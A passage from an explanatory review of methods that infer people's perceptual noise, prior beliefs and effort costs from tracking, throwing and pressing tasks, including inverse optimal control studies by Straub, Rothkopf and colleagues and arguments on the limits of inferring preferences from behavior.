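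Motor noise may matter less when a target is predictable. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* (2025) compares uncertainties about speed from an eye-tracking experiment with those from earlier judgment studies, and reports no significant overestimation. However, this comparison across experiments is less direct than one within the same three people.

### Fingers and eyes

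Straub and Rothkopf also applied the four models to an experiment that Bonnen and colleagues published in 2017. Three people followed a target with a finger while a motion tracker recorded the hand. The target moved in a random walk, with five different step sizes in separate blocks. The subjective actor was the best model for two people, and the bounded actor, which has accurate beliefs, was best for the third.

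Straub and Rothkopf also used this experiment for a stricter test, fitting the models to four of the step sizes and predicting the tracking at the fifth. The subjective actor made the best predictions in every case but one. Its estimates of σ also varied the least with which step size was left out, with a standard deviation of 0.25 arcminutes against 0.52 for the Kalman filter. This is better evidence for the subjective actor than its fit to the mouse data, because the models were predicting behavior under conditions they had not been fitted to. The results are only weak evidence that the σ estimates are accurate, since an estimate can be stable and still too large.

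The last data set came from Knöll and colleagues, who recorded the eye movements of a human, two macaques and a marmoset as they followed the center of a pattern of moving dots. The center tended to drift back toward the middle of the screen, so Straub and Rothkopf added this tendency to the dynamics. The subjective actor model again fit the data best. The data included no separate measurement of σ.

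### What the estimate of σ responds to

Later experiments show why it matters what the estimate of σ includes. In *Leveraging Continuous Psychophysics to Study Cognitive Control Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Dong, Grahek and colleagues (2025) fitted an LQG model with an effort cost to two tracking studies of 38 people each. The inferred perceptual noise fell when people expected to earn more for good tracking and rose when distractors moved in the opposite direction to the target.

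When more money is at stake, people may pay closer attention, which would reduce the noise in their perception even though the blob is no brighter. But they may also simply try harder, and the model may misattribute part of that effort to better vision. A forced-choice measurement under the same incentives would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

*Continuous psychophysics differentiates visual and motor performance across motor domains* (Pisu, Yildiran and colleagues, including Straub and Rothkopf, 2025) varied vision and movement separately. People tracked a target while wearing glasses that simulate poor eyesight, and with either their dominant or their other hand. Both the glasses and the weaker hand made the cursor's velocity match the target's less closely and delayed the response. Like Anna and Ben, people with poor eyesight and people with a clumsy hand look alike on these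 measures. Such data would test the four models well, since the glasses should raise σ but not σₘ, and switching to the weaker hand should raise σₘ but not σ.

Clinical researchers have adopted the method too. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024), a plan for research on emotional disorders, includes five minutes of tracking per person to estimate perceptual uncertainty, motor variability and effort cost. Comparisons between people would still be valid if σ were too large by the same factor for everyone, but the factor almost doubles at the lowest contrast, possibly because people stop trying. A patient who gives up sooner could therefore seem to have worse eyesight.

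### Estimating the gains without assuming optimality

*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior*, a one-page abstract from 2026, more directly tests the assumption that the cost of effort is constant. Sofia Gil-Rodrigo of Universitat Pompeu Fabra presented it at a neuroscience meeting in Barcelona, according to the poster list in CRM's *BARCCSYN 2026* (2026).

Straub and Rothkopf choose costs, beliefs and noise levels, then compute the gains K and L that are optimal for them. The Barcelona method instead estimates K and L directly from the recordings, so it needs neither a cost function nor the assumption that people act optimally. It alternates between estimating the person's hidden beliefs from the current gains and finding the gains that best fit those beliefs. It also includes internal noise, which the 2022 models lack. On simulated agents, it recovered the true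 parameters with less than 5 percent error, and it fitted several people's data in under five minutes on a laptop.

The method, applied to the 2015 tracking data of Bonnen and colleagues, shows that people's control gain, L, falls as the target gets harder to see. The 2022 models cannot capture this because they give each person one effort cost for all six contrasts. L does not depend on the noise in an LQG model, so each person must also have the same L at every contrast.

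If L really falls, the 2022 models have to account for the additional lag in some other way. Suppose that a person's K and L are both 0.5 for a certain blob, so that each delays the cursor by one step on average. If L falls to 0.4 for a fainter blob, its share of the delay rises to 1.5 steps. A model that keeps L at 0.5 could match the new delay only by lowering K to 0.4. With a step variance of 1, that would raise the estimated noise variance from 2 to 3.75, so σ would come out 37 percent too high even if the person's vision had not changed. In a real fit, the error would be smaller because such a large σ would not match the jitter. Still, an error in this direction could help explain why the estimates differ most from the forced-choice values at the lowest contrast.

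The estimator gains are also hard to reconcile with the simpler models. If a person has accurate beliefs and no internal noise, K should fall steadily as the target gets fainter, but in the Barcelona analysis it does not change in a single direction. The abstract attributes both results to sensory noise and internal noise rising together. This makes sense for K, because people should rely less on new observations when those observations are noisier, and more when their internal estimate is noisier.

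The abstract describes the falling control gains as a departure from "purely optimal predictions", but this applies only to the standard LQG model. Damiani and colleagues showed that, with internal noise, lower gains could be the best response to a harder task. They could also mean that the person has stopped caring about the target. A researcher can't tell which is true from the gains alone, because they describe how a person responds and not what the person is trying to achieve. Inferring the goal again requires a cost function and an assumption about how well the person minimizes it.

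## 2023 to 2025: telling goals apart from uncertainty and prior beliefs

People often move in order to see better, and an observer who overlooks this can mistake a search for information for a preference. Someone who carries a letter to the window, for example, may want more light to read it by, or may just like sitting there. This problem does not arise in the mouse-tracking experiments, because nothing people did with the mouse made the target easier to see. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) extended the group's method to tasks in which people may move to see better, and tested it on simulated agents.

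### Straight lines around a recorded path

In the LQG model, a command has the same effect wherever the body is. A real arm doesn't work like that. If an arm is one metre long and points 30 degrees above the horizontal, raising it by one degree lifts the hand 1.5 centimetres. At 80 degrees, the same movement lifts it only 0.3 centimetres. Straub and colleagues therefore replace the matrices A, B and H with general functions:

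xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, noise)

yₜ = h(xₜ, noise)

Over a small enough range, a smooth curve is close to a straight line, so one can still use matrices if they change from moment to moment. This is called linearization. The right matrices depend on the path, and the path depends on the solution, so the usual algorithm starts with a guessed path, linearizes around it, computes the best control gains, simulates the resulting path, and repeats until the path stops changing.

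The recorded path is already available, so Straub and colleagues linearize around it. They also need approximate commands, which were not recorded, so for each pair of successive states they find the command that would have come closest to producing the second from the first without noise. They use these commands only to determine where to linearize, not as data. One pass backward through the movement then gives the control gains L, and one pass forward gives the estimator gains K. The rest is belief tracking, as in 2021. For a simulated two-joint arm, finding the best parameters took a little over two minutes on one processor core.

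### Tests against a model of random choice

Straub and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that uses maximum causal entropy, a common way to model imperfect behavior. The baseline treats variability as random choice by an agent that knows the state of the world exactly, as does the exponential rule that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used in 2011.

For each of four tasks, they simulated 100 agents with different parameters and 50 movements per agent. They then measured how far the estimates were from the true values, as a fraction of the true values. The median errors were:

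| Simulated task | 2023 method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigating to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means an estimate is 11 percent too high or too low. An error of 1.99 means it is about three times the true value, since an estimate of a positive quantity can't be more than 100 percent too low.

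The paper calls reaching and navigation "human behavioral tasks", but it contains no human data for them, and the simulated agents behaved as the method assumes. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the baseline, because the errors cover noise levels as well as costs, and researchers normally use the baseline only to estimate costs. In the reaching task, the baseline did particularly badly on the noise levels, even when Straub and colleagues gave it the true commands.

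### A detour to the light

The most interesting test uses a problem from robotics called the light-dark domain. An agent has to end up at a target in a dark room with a light on one side. The error in its sense of position has a standard deviation of σ times its horizontal distance from the light. With σ at 0.2, the error is typically about 1 unit at a distance of 5 units and zero at the light. Because the target is in the dark, the agent has to move away from it, toward the light, to find out its own position. It can then approach the target with more confidence.

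The separation principle fails here because the agent's movements affect how well it can see. A detour can therefore be worth the effort even for an agent that cares only about reaching the target.

Straub and colleagues allowed for a second possible motive, that the agent prefers being near the light for its own sake. Their cost function adds up the squared distance from the target at the end, the effort along the way, and c times the squared horizontal distance from the light at every step, so a c above zero represents this preference. They simulated 100 paths of an agent with c at zero and σ at 0.2. As expected, it went to the light first and then to the target.

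Both methods recovered the target. The 2023 method also recovered values close to the true c and σ, and so correctly attributed the detour to the agent's poor vision. The baseline assumes that the agent always knows where it is and has nothing to learn from the light, so a researcher using it could explain the detour only by concluding that the agent likes the light. A robot with perfect sensors that adopted this inferred goal would make the same detour unnecessarily.

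This example shows that the mistake can happen, but not how common it is. In an appendix, Straub and colleagues repeated the test with 100 different parameter settings. The baseline failed completely to estimate σ, but its estimates of c were about as good as the new method's, and its estimates of the target's position were more consistent. Every agent in this larger test had at least a slight preference for the light, with c between 0.01 and 1, so the test did not repeat the case in which an agent has no such preference but one is inferred.

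The method's approximations also limit it. It represents a belief by a single bell curve, which works badly for someone who thinks their keys are either in the kitchen or in the car. The curve would be centered somewhere in between, where the person is sure the keys are not. Straub and colleagues also expect trouble with large numbers of parameters, partly because more of them could then compensate for one another.

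### Agents with a false picture of the world

The simulated agents of 2023 understood their tasks correctly. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues had started with agents that misunderstand theirs. They suggest that animals often seem to behave badly because they act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world, and call such behavior rational but not optimal. Their method, inverse rational control, infers both what the animal wants and how it thinks the world works.

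Their test task imitates a virtual reality experiment. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent has to travel to that spot and stop. It can judge its speed from the motion of the ground but sees no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its position. An agent that misjudges its speed will stop in the wrong place even if it values the reward highly.

Kwon and colleagues first trained a neural network to act well under every combination of rewards and beliefs in a chosen range. Their program then alternated between estimating what the agent had privately observed and adjusting the rewards and beliefs to make the agent's recorded actions more likely. They recovered the agent's parameters accurately from 500 simulated fireflies. They did not analyze real animals in that paper.

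Inverse rational control needs a recording of the agent's actions. These are easy to record in virtual reality, where people or animals steer with a device, but not when the actions are signals to muscles. The 2023 method needs only the resulting movement. However, it relies on linearization to find the best actions, while Kwon and colleagues use the network for this.

### A network that learns to decide

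In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Straub, Niehues and colleagues also train a network in advance, but for single decisions such as how hard to throw a ball. In their model, the person gets one noisy impression of the distance and combines it with a prior belief, which is what they expected before looking. They then choose a movement, which comes out somewhat larger or smaller than intended. The noise in both the impression and the movement grows in proportion to the distance.

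The best movement has the lowest expected cost. If the cost is the square of the miss, a formula gives the best movement. But a squared cost treats overshooting and undershooting alike, and someone throwing a ball toward a window would probably not weigh them equally. Most other cost functions have no such formula, so a computer has to search for the best movement separately for every trial and every setting of the parameters.

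The network replaces this search. In each round of training, it takes random parameter settings and impressions and outputs a movement for each. A program simulates many distances that the person would consider possible and many slightly different executions of the movement, calculates the average cost, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Training took ten minutes and did not require anyone to work out the right answers beforehand. Straub and colleagues could then compute a full distribution over a person's parameters from 60 trials in about ten seconds. In 100 simulated data sets with squared costs, the network's estimates were as accurate as those from the exact formula.

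In those tests they supplied the true perceptual uncertainty, σ, because the responses mostly show how much weight a person gives to their expectations. Someone with blurry vision and vague expectations gives those expectations about the same weight as someone with sharp vision and firm expectations. In a real experiment, researchers would have to measure σ separately, for instance with a forced-choice task.

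### Two reasons to fall short

Suppose a person repeatedly throws a ball at a target 10 metres away, and it lands at 9 metres on average. Perhaps they expected a distance of 8 metres and weight this expectation equally with what they see, so they believe the target is at 9. Or perhaps they see it correctly at 10, but dislike effort enough to make every throw 10 percent too short.

A target at 6 metres would distinguish these two explanations. The first predicts an overshoot to 7, and the second an undershoot to 5.4. But a person can have both a prior belief and a dislike of effort, and then extra distances are not enough. With a squared cost of missing and a squared cost of effort, the best movement in the model of Straub and colleagues is proportional to

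β × μ₀ʷ × m¹⁻ʷ

where m is the person's impression of the distance, μ₀ is the distance they expected, w is the weight of this expectation, and β is the fraction of the distance left after saving effort. Testing many distances reveals w, but β and μ₀ always appear in the same product. If w is one half, someone who expects 8 metres and makes every throw 10 percent shorter behaves exactly like someone who expects about 6.5 metres and doesn't mind effort. They match at every distance.

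Making the target harder to see helps tell the explanations apart, because people then rely more on their expectations. In the first example, doubling the variance of the sensory noise reduces the weight of what the person sees from one half to one third. The belief explanation now predicts a landing at 8.67 metres, while the effort explanation still predicts 9. Of the two people who matched at every distance, the one who expects 6.5 metres now throws about 3 percent less far than the other.

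Straub and colleagues tested this remedy on a simulated person with β set to 0.9. With 45 trials at each of two noise levels, they could estimate both the expected distance and the effort cost precisely. With 90 trials at a single noise level, both estimates were less certain and strongly correlated, so a higher expected distance could compensate for a higher effort cost.

The remedy works only if the person's effort cost stays the same when the target gets fainter. The 2026 reanalysis of Bonnen's tracking data gives some reason to doubt this, since people responded less forcefully to fainter targets. In the throwing example, someone who shortens throws by 10 percent for a clear target and by 13 percent for a faint one would also land the faint-target throws at about 8.67 metres, and so would look like someone with a prior belief.

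### Throwing, sliding, pressing and cycling

Straub and colleagues then compared seven cost functions on data from three earlier experiments and showed results for one person from each. The person throwing bean bags threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. In the model, this pattern came from a prior belief close to the actual average distance. An asymmetric cost function fit slightly better than the others.

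In the second experiment, people pressed a button for longer or shorter times to slide a virtual puck to a target. Estimates of the person's prior belief remained very uncertain, and the analysis could not distinguish the cost functions.

In the third experiment, people had to produce a certain force. A cost function with a penalty for effort fit best, but the inferred prior belief depended heavily on which cost function Straub and colleagues assumed. A researcher who simply assumed squared costs, as many do, could have reported a precise belief that resulted mostly from that assumption.

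Analyzing one person per task reveals little about people in general, so Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, analyzed everyone with complete data in each experiment. They also added two experiments in which people reproduced time intervals or distances they had cycled. Their hierarchical model gives each person their own parameters and estimates how these vary across the group, which allowed them to compare cost functions for a whole task.

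Asymmetric cost functions predicted the responses best in all five tasks, and squared costs were never the best. In four tasks, the best function also included a cost of effort. One of these appears to be the puck task, where the estimated cost of effort was close to zero, which would make sense because holding down a button takes little effort. The evidence that effort matters is therefore weaker than the count of four suggests.

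These results are good evidence against squared costs, at least in a model with these kinds of noise and beliefs. They are weaker evidence that people mind overshooting more than undershooting, or the reverse. Straub and colleagues had found in simulations that a fear of overshooting is easy to confuse with a belief that targets are close. Niehues and colleagues report no general problem with this kind of confusion, but they suspect it in the force and puck tasks because the group estimates of effort cost and prior belief were so uncertain there. They recommend new experiments with several levels of perceptual uncertainty.

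### What behavior alone cannot settle

Even a perfect experiment of this kind relies on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without such an assumption. In their setup, an observer sees only a person's actions, which result from a reward function, representing what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

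The person whose ball lands at 9 metres may want to hit the target and dislike effort. But they could also want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly. Or they could want the opposite and always choose the action that serves them worst. Such explanations can be made to fit everything the person would ever do, so further observation can't rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior is not the simplest, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program for "this person wants whatever they do" needs little more than a description of the behavior, whereas a realistic account has to spell out particular goals and biases. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so for every sensible account there is an equally simple one with the opposite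 goals. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and the argument holds only for languages that are not contrived to favor one answer.

This limits what the experiments by Rothkopf's group can establish, though it does not refute their work. Two noise levels can separate a prior belief from a dislike of effort because the model is built on the assumption that people combine information by Bayes' rule and minimize their expected cost. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs some assumption of this kind, which observation alone cannot provide. Experimenters in a laboratory do have other information, because they tell people what to aim for and can measure their eyesight separately.

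*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such information more generally, by recording people's behavior in tasks where their goals are known and learning from these examples how behavior relates to goals. This would help to the extent that people have the same biases in tasks where their goals are unknown.

The harm from a wrong assumption depends on the kind of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mild case. If people choose by the exponential rule but are only half as consistent as the researcher assumes, all the inferred rewards are half their true size. Their order and proportions stay the same, so the researcher still learns what people prefer.

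Errors about what a person knows are more serious. In the light-dark test, the baseline assumes the agent knows more than it does, and so infers a preference the agent doesn't have. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse case, where the researcher's data lack something the person saw. For example, a doctor may change a treatment because a patient looks pale. If the records don't mention this, a good decision can look like a mistake. Benac and colleagues developed an algorithm to estimate how much information may be missing, and tried it on simulations and intensive care data.

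### Learning from demonstrations and feedback

The same problem affects AI systems that learn from people. Straub and colleagues name imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task from demonstrations, as one use of the 2023 method. A demonstrator who sees poorly or tires easily will make movements that a robot need not copy, and modeling those limitations could help separate their effects from the demonstrator's goal. Straub and colleagues did not test this with human demonstrators.

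Rothkopf has also joined public criticism of how AI developers interpret human feedback. In July 2024, he, Dimitrakakis and five others organized a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organizers' joint description, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* (Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues), states that current approaches mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. The longer announcement by ICML (2024) applies this criticism to learning from demonstrations and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. It lists the assumptions that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback and all have similar opinions. The organizers did not propose inverse optimal control as the solution.

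The clearest practical use may be in medicine. Straub and colleagues (2024) point out that patients find continuous movement tasks easier than long series of forced choices. They also warn that someone could use such methods to infer people's uncertainties and costs without their consent, and Kwon and colleagues mention the risk of manipulation. Straub and colleagues consider their own method far from harmful uses because it applies to controlled experiments, but they still call for informed consent and ethical review. The amount of data needed offers little protection, because two minutes of tracking were enough for a fairly precise estimate of σ in the 2022 simulations. Many video games already record how a player's cursor follows a target whose motion the developer knows exactly.
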